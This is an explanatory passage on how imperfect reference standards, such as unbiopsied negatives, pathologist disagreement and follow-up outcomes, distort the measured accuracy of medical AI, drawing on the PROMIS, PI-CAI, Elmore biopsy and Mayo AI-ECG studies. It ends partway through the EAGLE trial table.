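No correction is needed if every patient has the biopsy. Ahmed, El-Shater Bosaily and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of multi-parametric MRI and TRUS biopsy in prostate cancer (PROMIS)*, enrolled 740 men at 11 British centres between 2012 and 2015. The study did not involve AI. Radiologists scored each scan from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 or more as suspicious.

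Each man then had two biopsies in one session under general or spinal anaesthetic. The first was the reference standard, a template mapping biopsy, in which doctors take a core of tissue every 5 millimetres throughout the prostate. The second was a standard biopsy of 10 to 12 cores, which uses ultrasound to guide the needle but does not aim at a particular tumour. The patients, the doctors taking the samples and the pathologists examining the tissue did not know what the MRI had shown, so the scan could not influence where the needles went or how the pathologists graded the cells.

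Of the 576 men who completed all the tests, 408 had some cancer. Many prostate tumours are unlikely to cause harm, so the researchers looked for "clinically significant" cancer. Their main definition required either a biopsy core containing at least 6 millimetres of cancer or a Gleason score of 4+3 or more. The Gleason score combines the grades of the tumour's main growth patterns, with the more common pattern first, so 4+3 is worse than 3+4.

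| | Significant cancer | No cancer, or insignificant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious scan | 213 | 205 | 418 |
| Negative scan | 17 | 141 | 158 |
| Total | 230 | 346 | 576 |

MRI had a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 41% and a positive predictive value of 51%. If doctors had biopsied only the 418 men with suspicious scans, they would have found none of the 17 cancers that MRI missed, so the apparent sensitivity would have been 100%.

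The number of missed tumours depends on what counts as significant. All 17 missed tumours scored Gleason 3+4 or lower, which is some reassurance. But when Ahmed and colleagues counted every tumour scoring 3+4 or higher as significant, whatever its length, the share of men with a negative scan who had a significant tumour rose from 11% to 24%.

The standard biopsy did much worse than the scan, finding 111 of the 230 significant cancers, or 48%. Some earlier studies had used this biopsy as their reference standard. If a radiologist in one of those studies correctly marked a tumour that the biopsy missed, the finding was recorded as a false alarm.

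In 13 men, the standard biopsy found significant cancer that the template biopsy had missed. These diagnoses were the standard biopsy's only false positives, and they counted as false because the analysis plan gave the template biopsy precedence, even though a pathologist had seen the cancer.

### What it cost the men

Of the 740 men enrolled, 44 (5.9%) had a serious adverse event. Eight developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 576 who completed the tests, 58 had urinary retention (they could not empty their bladders properly). Ahmed and colleagues describe sampling at 5-millimetre intervals as "too invasive for routine clinical use".

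Of the 740 men, 164 did not finish the study, including 69 whose prostates were too large and 52 who no longer wished to take part. Ahmed and colleagues report that the men who left resembled those who stayed, but acknowledge that excluding men with large prostates may have reduced the number correctly cleared.

Such a study was easier to justify at the time than it would be now. Doctors had already advised each participant to have a biopsy because of his blood test, examination or family history, so the study only made the biopsy more thorough. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of such men, those with negative scans, might safely skip biopsy. Guidelines in Europe, the UK and the United States now recommend MRI before biopsy. Researchers repeating PROMIS would have to ask men with reassuring scans to undergo an anaesthetic and dozens of needle samples, mainly for the benefit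 of the study.

Ahmed and colleagues cite one other prospective comparison of MRI with template biopsy, an Australian study that reported similar sensitivity (96%) and specificity (36%). That study was unblinded, was run at a single centre, and took fewer cores.

### PI-CAI: follow-up where there was no biopsy

Studies of AI need far more scans than PROMIS collected, so they mostly rely on hospital records. The largest comparison of AI with radiologists on prostate MRI is PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging–Cancer AI), which Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. They collected 10,207 examinations of 9,129 men from the Netherlands and Norway, used 9,207 to train and tune the system, and kept 1,000 for testing. The system combined the project's five best algorithms. It also used the patient's age, PSA level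 and prostate volume, so its score reflects more than the image.

On 400 of the test scans, the system had an AUC of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.86 for 62 radiologists from 20 countries. When the researchers set it to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 89.4%, it raised half as many false alarms as they did.

The system lost this advantage when compared with the readings that hospitals had made in routine practice, which it roughly matched. Across all 1,000 test scans, at the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the system and 69.0% for the routine readings. The study's abstract states that non-inferiority "was not confirmed", which is puzzling because the lower confidence limit it gives for the difference is −4 percentage points, within the margin of −5.

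Routine radiologists had help that the 62 readers lacked, including the patient's history and advice from colleagues. The way the researchers determined who had significant cancer probably also favoured the routine readings. They used differential verification, as in MASAI. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* that men with positive scans had a biopsy, while those with negative scans had either no biopsy or a systematic one, which samples the prostate in a regular pattern. The researchers counted a man as free of significant cancer only if he had at least three years of follow-up without a diagnosis, and the median follow-up was five years.

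As with MASAI's stored outcomes, if only the AI system would have flagged a tumour and neither systematic biopsy nor follow-up found it, the AI's correct flag counted as a false alarm and the radiologist's miss counted as a correct negative.

Three years of follow-up may be too short for this cancer. Ahmed and colleagues cite a trial that assigned men with prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring and found no difference in deaths from the disease after a median of ten years. A tumour that takes so long to kill could easily stay undiagnosed for three years. Still, follow-up is much better than assuming that every negative scan was right, and it allowed the researchers to test the system on 1,000 men without any extra biopsies.

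### When the radiologist's reading becomes the truth

Some later studies make that assumption. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) tested a commercial system called Pi on 252 patients at six British sites. Men with a negative scan and no biopsy "were assumed to be negative". Most of them had a low PSA level for the size of their prostate, so the assumption was probably right for most. But if a radiologist missed a cancer in one of these men, the study would count the radiologist as right, and would count Pi as wrong if it found the cancer. The radiologists' AUC was 0.95 and Pi's was 0.91, but those figures don't show how much of the gap reflects a real difference in accuracy.

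Leaving out the men without a biopsy creates a different problem, because the men who remain are more likely to have cancer. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) covers 959 men, all biopsied, and 86.5% of them had significant cancer, more than twice the share in PROMIS. Specificity was 20.9% for radiologists and 37.2% for the AI system. These percentages come from only about 130 men without significant cancer, all of whom doctors had considered worth a biopsy, so they are a poor guide to how often either would raise a false alarm among all men who have a scan.

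Saha and colleagues' 2025 protocol sets out how they will test PI-CAI's successor on 2,010 men from the three trials with many missing results. They expect the radiologists' apparent sensitivity to be close to 100%, because almost nobody checked the negative readings. So their main measure will be whether the system agrees with the "standard of care diagnosis" about as often as an average radiologist does, rather than accuracy. That diagnosis comes from a pathologist if there was a biopsy, and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists who agree.

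This lets the researchers include every man, but there is no outcome check for those without a biopsy. For these men, the system's score measures its agreement with experts reading the same scan, so the score falls if the system detects a tumour the experts cannot see.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when most men do not have the disease. In the trial with the most cancer, the researchers estimated the cancer rate at 30% and the average radiologist's agreement at 67.5%, and they will accept agreement up to five percentage points lower from the system. A system that called every man healthy would agree with 70% of the diagnoses, and with 476 men its lower confidence limit would be about 66%, enough to pass. The main measure alone would not reveal this problem, but the researchers would still notice it because the protocol sets the threshold by balancing sensitivity against specificity and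 also includes the AUC.

To calculate the AUC, the researchers will fill in the missing diagnoses by multiple imputation. For each man without a verified diagnosis, they will generate 100 possible diagnoses, starting from a 3% probability of significant cancer and adjusting it for his age and PSA level. They base the 3% on PI-CAI's outcomes, a repeat screening round in one of the trials, and a review of 42 studies.

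PROMIS found such tumours, at the same grade (3+4 or higher), in 24% of men with negative scans. In the trial of 476 men, a 30% rate means about 143 cancers, and 156 men were unverified. Radiologists who flagged all 143 would have a sensitivity of 97% if 3% of the unverified men had such tumours, and 79% if 24% did.

The higher figure may be too high for this trial, since PROMIS used older, weaker scanners. Its dense sampling also finds small tumours that an ordinary biopsy would miss and that may never cause trouble. The 3% figure may be more relevant to a doctor deciding whether a man can go home. But the PROMIS figure is more relevant to an overseer checking whether a tumour was there when the system marked one, because a tumour can exist for years without being diagnosed.

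### Results with AI in use

Prospective studies, which test a system on new patients as they arrive, avoid some of the problems of old records. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (2025) describes doctors' use of a system called ProAI in 1,978 consecutive examinations. Its AUC was 0.92, close to the 0.93 from earlier external tests, and radiologists' workload fell by 32%. This is useful evidence that the system kept working in clinical use. But a prospective study does not necessarily biopsy men with negative scans, and its AUC can be no more reliable than the diagnoses used to calculate it.

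A 2025 study by Twilt and colleagues reused PI-CAI's scans and follow-up, with 61 readers assessing 360 scans with and without the AI system's output. The readers' average AUC was 0.882 without the output and 0.916 with it, while the system alone reached 0.947. The readers therefore gained only about half of what they could have gained by adopting the system's scores. They may have rejected correct flags because they saw nothing at the marked place, as happened in breast screening, but this can't be confirmed from the overall figures.

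*Evaluating an AI-driven triaging workflow for MRI-based clinically significant prostate cancer diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) simulated letting the system decide the clearest cases alone. The system decided 195 of 400 examinations, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% each, and left the rest to radiologists. If a hospital adopted this workflow, the system's negative readings would help determine who goes without a biopsy, so cancers the system missed would be as hard to find as those radiologists miss now.

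### Biopsying a random share of the negatives

Cronin and Vickers suggest a compromise: plan from the start to biopsy a random sample of people with negative tests. Random selection makes the Begg and Greenes assumption true by design, but the sample still has to be large enough to contain a reasonable number of misses.

The PROMIS results give an idea of how large the random sample of men with negative scans needs to be. Suppose doctors had biopsied every man with a suspicious scan but only 16 of the 158 men with negative scans, chosen at random. About one time in seven, those 16 would have included none of the 17 men whose cancer the scan missed, and the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%. If they had included four, the estimate would have been 84%. The true figure was 93%. With a random half of the men with negative scans, or 79 men, the estimate would usually have fallen between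 90% and 96%, which is close enough to be useful, and the other half would have been spared a biopsy.

PROMIS needed relatively few biopsies to find missed cancers, because 11% of the men with negative scans had significant cancer by its main definition. If the rate were 3%, doctors would need to biopsy about 570 men with negative scans to find 17 missed cancers. At the complication rates in PROMIS, around 57 of those men would have urinary retention and eight would develop sepsis. A standard biopsy should cause fewer complications, but it found fewer than half of the significant cancers in PROMIS, so an audit that relied on it would undercount the system's misses.

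Most of the men who took these risks would gain nothing. Some would learn of a dangerous tumour early, but others would learn of a harmless one and perhaps have treatment they did not need. Cronin and Vickers make no general recommendation, and say the decision depends on how common the disease is and how invasive the test is.

A biopsy is easier to justify when the AI system has flagged a man whom the radiologist cleared, because the flag is some evidence of cancer. Doctors could biopsy all of these men and only a small random sample of those whom both had cleared. Most of the biopsies would then test whether the system detects cancers that radiologists miss, and the random sample would still give an estimate of what both had missed. The Stockholm MRI trial used the same reasoning.

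Men chosen at random for biopsy can refuse it, and a man with a negative scan has good reason to. One who accepts may do so because his father had prostate cancer or because he has symptoms he has not mentioned. If many refuse, the men who have the biopsy may no longer resemble the rest, and the correction again depends on an untested assumption.

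## Skin and breast biopsies: when pathologists disagree

Every man in PROMIS had a biopsy, but a pathologist still had to examine the tissue under a microscope and decide whether it was cancer. That visual judgement is usually much better than the one it checks, because the pathologist can see individual cells. Even so, two pathologists may disagree about the same slide, and one pathologist may read it differently on different days.

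Two large American studies led by the physician Joann Elmore measured how often this happens, first with breast biopsies and then with skin.

### The same slide, different diagnoses

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, chose 240 biopsies at random from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, including extra borderline cases to measure agreement on them precisely. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists examined all 240 separately and agreed on the diagnosis for 180. They settled the rest by discussion at day-long meetings.

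Next, 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read 60 of the slides, which produced 6,900 diagnoses to compare with the panel's.

| Panel's diagnosis | Agreed with panel | Chose something less serious | Chose something more serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

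Atypia means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise a woman's risk of developing it. When the panel had called a slide atypia, the other pathologists disagreed slightly more than half the time. A woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have surgery, radiation or hormone treatment she does not need.

The panel also found these slides hard. Before the discussions, its members' own diagnoses matched the final consensus for 97% of the invasive cancers but only 80% of the atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who re-read their own breast biopsies after six months repeated their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia.

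The skin study grew out of Elmore's experience as a patient, when three readings of a single biopsy ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) used 240 biopsies of melanocytic lesions, which are growths of pigment cells that include moles and melanomas. *Achieving consensus for the histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic lesions* (Carney, Reisch and colleagues) describes how three specialists set the reference diagnosis by separately sorting the slides into five classes and then discussing them. In the study, 187 pathologists from ten states read 48 slides each. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same glass slides again without being told that they had seen them before.

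| Class | Example | Agreed with panel | Same pathologist chose the same class again |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

(The agreement column groups slides by the panel's class, and the last column by the pathologist's own first reading.)

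Each class has its own suggested treatment, from none for class I to wide surgery and perhaps a lymph node biopsy for class V. Disagreement was high in the three middle classes even when the researchers replaced the panel's diagnosis with the most common one among the participating specialists, or among all participants. More than 40% of readings in those classes still differed from the replacement diagnosis.

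Both studies made the task harder than usual by including many borderline cases and giving pathologists only one slide per case, with no option to order extra stains or ask a colleague. Most skin biopsies in practice are ordinary moles, and after adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses. But they also estimated that the panel would reclassify 16% of the patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma into the two mildest classes.

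### How a perfect reader scores 90%

Errors in the reference diagnoses limit what an overseer can learn about an AI system that reads slides. Suppose three systems each read the same 1,000 slides, which show either cancer or no cancer, and the reference diagnosis is wrong for 100 of them.

| System | Slides it gets wrong | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | None | 100% | 90% |
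| Imitator | The same 100 as the reference | 90% | 100% |
| Poor imitator | Those 100 and 100 others | 80% | 90% |

If the reference standard is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a system that is always right will have a measured accuracy of 1 − *e*. In this example, the perfect reader and the poor imitator get the same score, so the overseer cannot tell them apart, and an overseer who picks the highest score will choose the imitator over both. A second look at the 100 disputed slides would correct only the errors that pathologists can see.

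An error rate of 10% is realistic for difficult slides. If only DCIS and invasive cancer count as cancer, 710 of the breast study's 6,900 readings (10.3%) conflicted with the panel. The skin estimates imply that, if the panel is right, a perfect system tested against ordinary pathologists' diagnoses would reject at least 16% of their invasive melanomas, so its measured sensitivity could not exceed 84%.

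Using a panel as the reference raises the limit on the accuracy a study can measure, but doesn't remove it. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* describes an AI system built on 240 breast slides that three experts had labelled by consensus, and compares it with 87 pathologists. As in PI-CAI, a correct answer that the reference standard had missed would have counted as a mistake.

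### The argument of Adamson and Welch

So far, a "right" diagnosis has meant one that names the cells correctly. Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who studies overdiagnosis, argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019) that this is the wrong goal for early-stage cancer in general, including skin cancer.

Patients want to know whether an untreated tumour will cause symptoms or kill them, which depends on how it develops over time. A pathologist sees the tissue at one moment and defines cancer by how it looks. In passages quoted by Healthcare IT News, Adamson and Welch contrast this "static observation" with the "dynamic process" of a tumour's development. They accept that machine learning will make diagnoses more consistent, but say the diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". An AI system trained on pathologists' labels learns to recognise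 what pathologists call cancer, including tumours that would never cause harm.

Adamson and Welch also expect AI to increase the number of such diagnoses. Software reads slides faster and more cheaply than people do, so doctors may send it more tissue from more patients. A month later, they restated the argument in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* and added that AI will find subtler abnormalities on mammograms, leading to more biopsies and more borderline slides for pathologists to judge.

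The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, because Elmore and colleagues acknowledge in their breast study that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than other pathologists' do. The forecast of more overdiagnosis is less certain, because it depends on how doctors use the software. In the skin study's estimates, ordinary pathologists chose too serious a class in 8.0% of cases and too mild a class in 9.2%, so a system that matched the panel would make diagnoses milder almost as often as it made them more serious. Any large increase in overdiagnosis would have to come from doctors testing more people or taking more tissue, as Adamson and Welch fear.

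### Why overdiagnosis shows only in groups

*Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, distinguishes overdiagnosis from false positives. Further investigation can expose a false positive, but an overdiagnosed tumour meets the pathological criteria for the disease, so a second pathologist would confirm it. None of the 12 studies in the review reported how much overdiagnosis there was.

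Following the patient rarely settles the disagreement either, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done. If a patient leaves a small melanoma untreated and dies of something else without ever having symptoms from it, the melanoma was overdiagnosed, but nobody could have known this while she was alive.

A comparison of groups can show how many people were overdiagnosed. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200,000 people to two equal groups and give one group regular skin checks for ten years. By the end, doctors have diagnosed 600 melanomas in the checked group and 400 in the other. Some of the extra 200 are early diagnoses, so when the checks stop, the unchecked group should start to catch up as its slower tumours cause symptoms. If the totals settle at 800 and 700 after another ten or fifteen years, about 100 of the 600 people diagnosed during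 the checks were overdiagnosed. Each of the 600 had about a one in six chance of being overdiagnosed, but the data can't be used to identify which 100 were.

The same reasoning applies to the extra slow-growing cancers in MASAI's AI arm, and it's why that trial needs later screening rounds.

Without a randomised trial, researchers can compare trends in diagnoses and deaths, but these are harder to interpret. Melanoma diagnoses have risen quickly. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, attribute this largely to ultraviolet exposure, whereas Elmore's skin study raises the possibility of overdiagnosis. More sun damage should eventually increase both diagnoses and deaths, while more skin checks could increase diagnoses alone. But better treatment can also keep deaths steady while dangerous melanomas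 become more common, so a flat death rate suggests overdiagnosis but doesn't prove it.

### Larger panels

One response to disagreement is to ask more pathologists. Haggenmüller and colleagues collected 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German university hospitals and had eight international experts sort each into invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). For melanoma in situ, they were unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases. Looking at the same slides, one expert diagnosed it in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%.

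The panel's diagnosis differed from the original hospital's in 118 cases (14.9%). In 11 of these, all eight experts agreed with one another, so the hospital had probably made a mistake. Catching such mistakes is a good reason to use a panel. Haggenmüller and colleagues also warn that a neural network trained on wrong labels can learn the errors. They are offering their images and panel diagnoses to other researchers, partly for building AI tools.

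But some of those labels reflect one person's judgement. When fewer than five experts agreed on a diagnosis, the most experienced member decided. Of all the experts, he diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and melanoma in situ least often. He settled 72 cases, 37 of them as invasive melanoma. Of the 103 cases labelled as invasive melanoma up to a millimetre thick, 34 got that label from him. A system trained on this collection would partly learn his threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

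In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma centre reviewed 121 tumours and reached a radically different diagnosis in a quarter of them. The new diagnosis was milder about as often as it was more serious. Only the patients' later health could show whether the first or second diagnosis was better.

Hospitals can't send every slide to a panel, so they have to choose which ones to send. Pathologists have some idea of when they might be wrong. In the breast study, they agreed with the panel in 82% of readings when they did not want a second opinion and in 63% when they did. But nearly half of all disagreements with the panel came from readings for which the pathologist did not want a second opinion.

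### Making disagreement a category

Adamson and Welch propose recording pathologists' disagreements in the training labels instead of settling them by vote. As Riboldi (2020) reports in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, they would have a diverse panel read each training slide and sort the slides into three groups: those that everyone calls cancer, those that nobody does, and those on which the panel disagrees. An AI system trained on these labels could identify slides in the third group, where milder treatment might be reasonable.

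This is more honest than a forced choice, and it would stop the training process from treating one side of an evenly split panel as wrong. But the size of the middle group depends on the number of pathologists on the panel. If each pathologist independently has a 5% chance of dissenting on a slide, three will be unanimous 86% of the time and eight only 66%. Developers would need to fix the number of pathologists, and perhaps count a panel of eight as agreeing when only one dissents.

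Adamson and Welch also suggest in their newspaper article that patients whose pathologists disagree should be more optimistic than those whose cancer is obvious to everyone. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by following both groups. Until they do, the middle category shows which tumours pathologists are unsure about, and these may or may not be the harmless ones.

A bolder idea is to stop calling the mildest lesions cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* reviews the evidence for doing this with low-risk DCIS. Pathologists would have to agree on which cases are low-risk, but the review describes weak agreement on the features they use for grading. Agreement scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 across studies, with most below 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

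### Molecular tests

Laboratory tests of a tumour's genes or chromosomes depend less on visual judgment. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* calls the microscope diagnosis of melanoma a "14-karat gold standard" (14-karat gold is a little over half gold) and presents molecular markers as a way to improve on it.

A molecular test may be more repeatable, but someone still has to decide which results indicate a dangerous tumour. If researchers set that threshold by comparing the results with pathologists' diagnoses, the pathologists' disagreements affect the test too. Researchers can avoid this by using records of which tumours later spread, but they have to wait for those outcomes.

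Molecular tests can still quickly check some AI findings. *Meningioma in the modern era* describes AI models that examine ordinary slides of meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and infer whether the cells have lost part of chromosome 1. A laboratory can test the same tissue for the missing piece without asking a pathologist to judge the slide or waiting to see how the patient fares. The test checks only the model's inference about the chromosome, not whether the tumour will grow back.

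### AI trained or tested on what happened to patients

Some recent systems predict a patient's outcome directly from the slide, without the pathologist's diagnosis. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* describes one for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The developers trained it on patients in Cologne, Munich and Bonn, some of whose cancers had progressed. They report that it predicts progression better than the clinical and pathological features doctors normally use, and that it relies on patterns people cannot perceive. Its predictions have to be tested against progression to show whether those patterns are useful, because pathologists' labels would not reflect them.

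Even with outcome labels, the model was not reliable everywhere. When the developers trained it on patients from one city and tested it on the other two, results ranged from no better than guessing to an AUC of 0.84.

*HistoNav* reports a larger test in colorectal cancer, with 2,095 patients from three separate cohorts. The system used routine slides to sort patients by risk. After five years, 93.2% of the low-risk patients had not died of their cancer, compared with 84.3% of the intermediate group and 69.3% of the high-risk group. The developers have applied for a patent, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the difference between low-risk and high-risk patients is too large to be due to chance.

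The figures also show that a single patient's outcome is weak evidence for or against a prediction. Most of the high-risk patients did not die of their cancer within five years, and some of the low-risk patients did. Checking the predictions, like checking a positive predictive value, requires outcomes from many patients.

Deaths also take a long time to accumulate. At HistoNav's low-risk rate, an overseer would have to follow about 1,470 patients for five years to observe 100 deaths from the disease. The typical expert on Haggenmüller's panel reviews 1,150 skin lesions a month, and at that pace could label 1,470 slides in under six weeks. An overseer can therefore get expert labels much sooner, but they describe what the cells look like rather than what the tumour does. As a compromise, an overseer could track spread to other organs, which usually comes before death and affects more patients.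 But doctors find it only if they look, and a pathologist may have to confirm it from another slide.

As with stored mammograms, using old slides can shorten the wait for outcomes, and most studies of this kind do so. Lou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based pathomics signature for prognosis*, studied past colorectal patients from several hospitals. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in pathology, finds that the evidence on predicting outcomes is mostly retrospective and more mixed than the evidence on detecting cancer. It recommends using these systems alongside ordinary pathology until prospective studies show that they help.

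Treatment complicates all of these outcomes. If surgery cures a dangerous tumour, the records show a patient who stayed well, as they would if the tumour had been harmless. The skin carcinoma and colorectal systems also start from patients already diagnosed with cancer, so we can learn little from their results about the atypia and abnormal moles that pathologists disagree about. For those lesions, old records can reveal missed cancers but not harmless lesions mistaken for cancer. A patient whose melanoma was called a mole may have come back with advanced disease if the biopsy did not remove all of it. But when a pathologist called a harmless mole a melanoma, a surgeon cut it out, and the patient's good health afterwards looked like the result of successful treatment.

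## Heart weakness read from an electrocardiogram and checked by ultrasound

AI systems can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and routine recording, and flag patients whose heart may be pumping weakly. Doctors can then check with an ultrasound scan, which can show within days whether the heart is weak and does not harm the patient. This check has few of the drawbacks of the reference standards discussed so far, which have been invasive, slow or dependent on a pathologist's judgment.

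### Electricity and pumping

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat begins as an electrical signal that spreads through the muscle and makes it contract. The standard 12-lead ECG traces that signal from twelve angles. Doctors mostly use it to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks.

Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, that leaves with each beat. If the ventricle holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after contracting, it has pumped out 70, giving an ejection fraction of 58%, which is normal. Someone with a much lower figure may feel well for years, although treatment could already help. Doctors measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the chamber filling and emptying.

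The ECG shows the signal that triggers the contraction, but not how much blood the contraction moves. A damaged heart can still alter the trace, and *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* mentions thickened muscle, enlarged chambers and signal delays as changes that doctors can sometimes recognise. But these signs don't reliably show how well the heart pumps, and *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* describes the ordinary ECG as having low sensitivity and low positive predictive value for a weak left ventricle.

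### Labels from a second instrument

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, trained a neural network to detect weak ventricles from ECGs. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* used the records of 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an ultrasound, no more than 14 days apart according to *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis*, a German review. The researchers labelled each ECG from the ultrasound, and the network learned to pick out patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. If cardiologists had labelled the ECGs by eye, the network would have learned to repeat their judgement, including its limits.

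The researchers then tested the network on 52,870 other patients, and its AUC was 0.93. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the counts used to calculate the other accuracy figures.

| | Ejection fraction 35% or less | Ejection fraction above 35% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,567 | 6,977 | 10,544 |
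| Not flagged | 564 | 41,762 | 42,326 |
| Total | 4,131 | 48,739 | 52,870 |

Sensitivity was 86.3%, specificity was 85.7% and the positive predictive value was 34%, so about two flags in three were false alarms. Heart weakness was also more common in the patients tested, at 7.8%, than in the public. At a base rate of 2%, the positive predictive value would fall to about 11%. That would be a poor reason to do a needle biopsy, but it may be enough to justify an ultrasound.

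Ultrasound estimates of ejection fraction are also imperfect and can differ by several percentage points between scans, yet a patient measured at 36% counted as a false alarm in this study. But unlike an AI system that reads the same slides as the pathologists who label them, the network received only the ECG, so it could not learn to copy ultrasound errors unrelated to the ECG. Errors caused by an irregular heartbeat are a partial exception, because the irregularity also appears on the ECG.

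### False alarms that later proved right

Attia and colleagues also followed patients whose ultrasound had been normal. Those the network had flagged later developed an ejection fraction of 35% or less at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Some apparent false positives may therefore have been early detections. Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, says in Medical Xpress' *Study uses AI to create inexpensive* (2019) that the test "presumably" picks up slight changes in the ECG that appear before the muscle weakens.

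The network may have picked up risk rather than early disease. An ECG can contain traces of an old heart attack or of years of high blood pressure, and patients with either are more likely to develop a weak ventricle later, even if their heart still pumps normally. HealthDay's *AI Can Accurately Detect Left Ventricular Dysfunction From Electrocardiograms* (2026) reports that adding clinical data to a newer set of models brought no significant improvement over the ECG alone. This doesn't settle the question, because the ECG may contain much of the same information about risk as the clinical records, or it may contain signs of disease that make those records unnecessary.

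Differences in how often patients were scanned could also have widened the gap. Doctors needed another ultrasound to discover that a ventricle had weakened, and patients with odd-looking traces or more symptoms probably had more scans. Doctors could not have been reacting to the network's flags, because the researchers ran the network on stored traces. In some patients, the first ultrasound may also have missed a weakness that the network correctly flagged.

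In a 2026 press release, the company AccurKardia reports a similar result for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. It says that patients whom its system flagged, but whose ultrasound showed no disease, had 4.4 times the risk of later hospitalisation for the condition over a median of 6.2 years. The company suggests that its system may detect electrical changes before any structural damage is visible. That is possible, but the alternative explanation about risk applies here too.

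A doctor might watch a flagged patient more closely whether the system detects signs in the electrocardiogram that people can't see or only estimates risk from known factors. An overseer has more reason to care which it is, because only the first requires superhuman perception. One way to find out would be to match flagged and unflagged patients by age and medical history, then give them all ultrasounds on the same schedule.

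Even if every false alarm in a patient who later developed a weak ventricle counted as an early detection, most of the false alarms would still be false. Suppose a weak ventricle develops over several years in 2% of the patients the network correctly cleared and 8% of those it falsely flagged. These rates are invented, but they match the fourfold difference. Applying them to the test group changes the results as follows.

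| | On the day | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, weak ventricle | 3,567 | 4,125 |
| Flagged, no weak ventricle | 6,977 | 6,419 |
| Not flagged, weak ventricle | 564 | 1,399 |
| Not flagged, no weak ventricle | 41,762 | 40,927 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 39% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 75% |

The positive predictive value rises because 558 people first counted as false alarms have since become ill, but sensitivity falls because 835 people whom the network cleared have also become ill. A developer who counts the first group as successes also has to count the second as misses.

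When an AI system flags an electrocardiogram, it can be wrong that the ventricle is weak now but right that it will be weak within five years. An overseer therefore has to decide which claim to test, and over what period, before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise the developer can excuse any false alarm by saying that the disease has not appeared yet.

### EAGLE: half of the flagged patients had the scan

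The Mayo researchers next tested whether showing doctors the network's results would lead to more diagnoses. Yao and colleagues (2021) report the trial, EAGLE, in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals to see the AI results or to provide usual care. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care between August 2019 and March 2020.

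When the network flagged a patient in the AI arm, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes the follow-up emails sent to clinicians who neither ordered an ultrasound nor gave a reason for not ordering one. The network also analyzed the ECGs in the usual-care arm, but the clinicians there did not see the results. This let the researchers compare flagged patients in both arms.

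The main outcome was a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, here 50% or less, within 90 days of the ECG.

| | AI results shown | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
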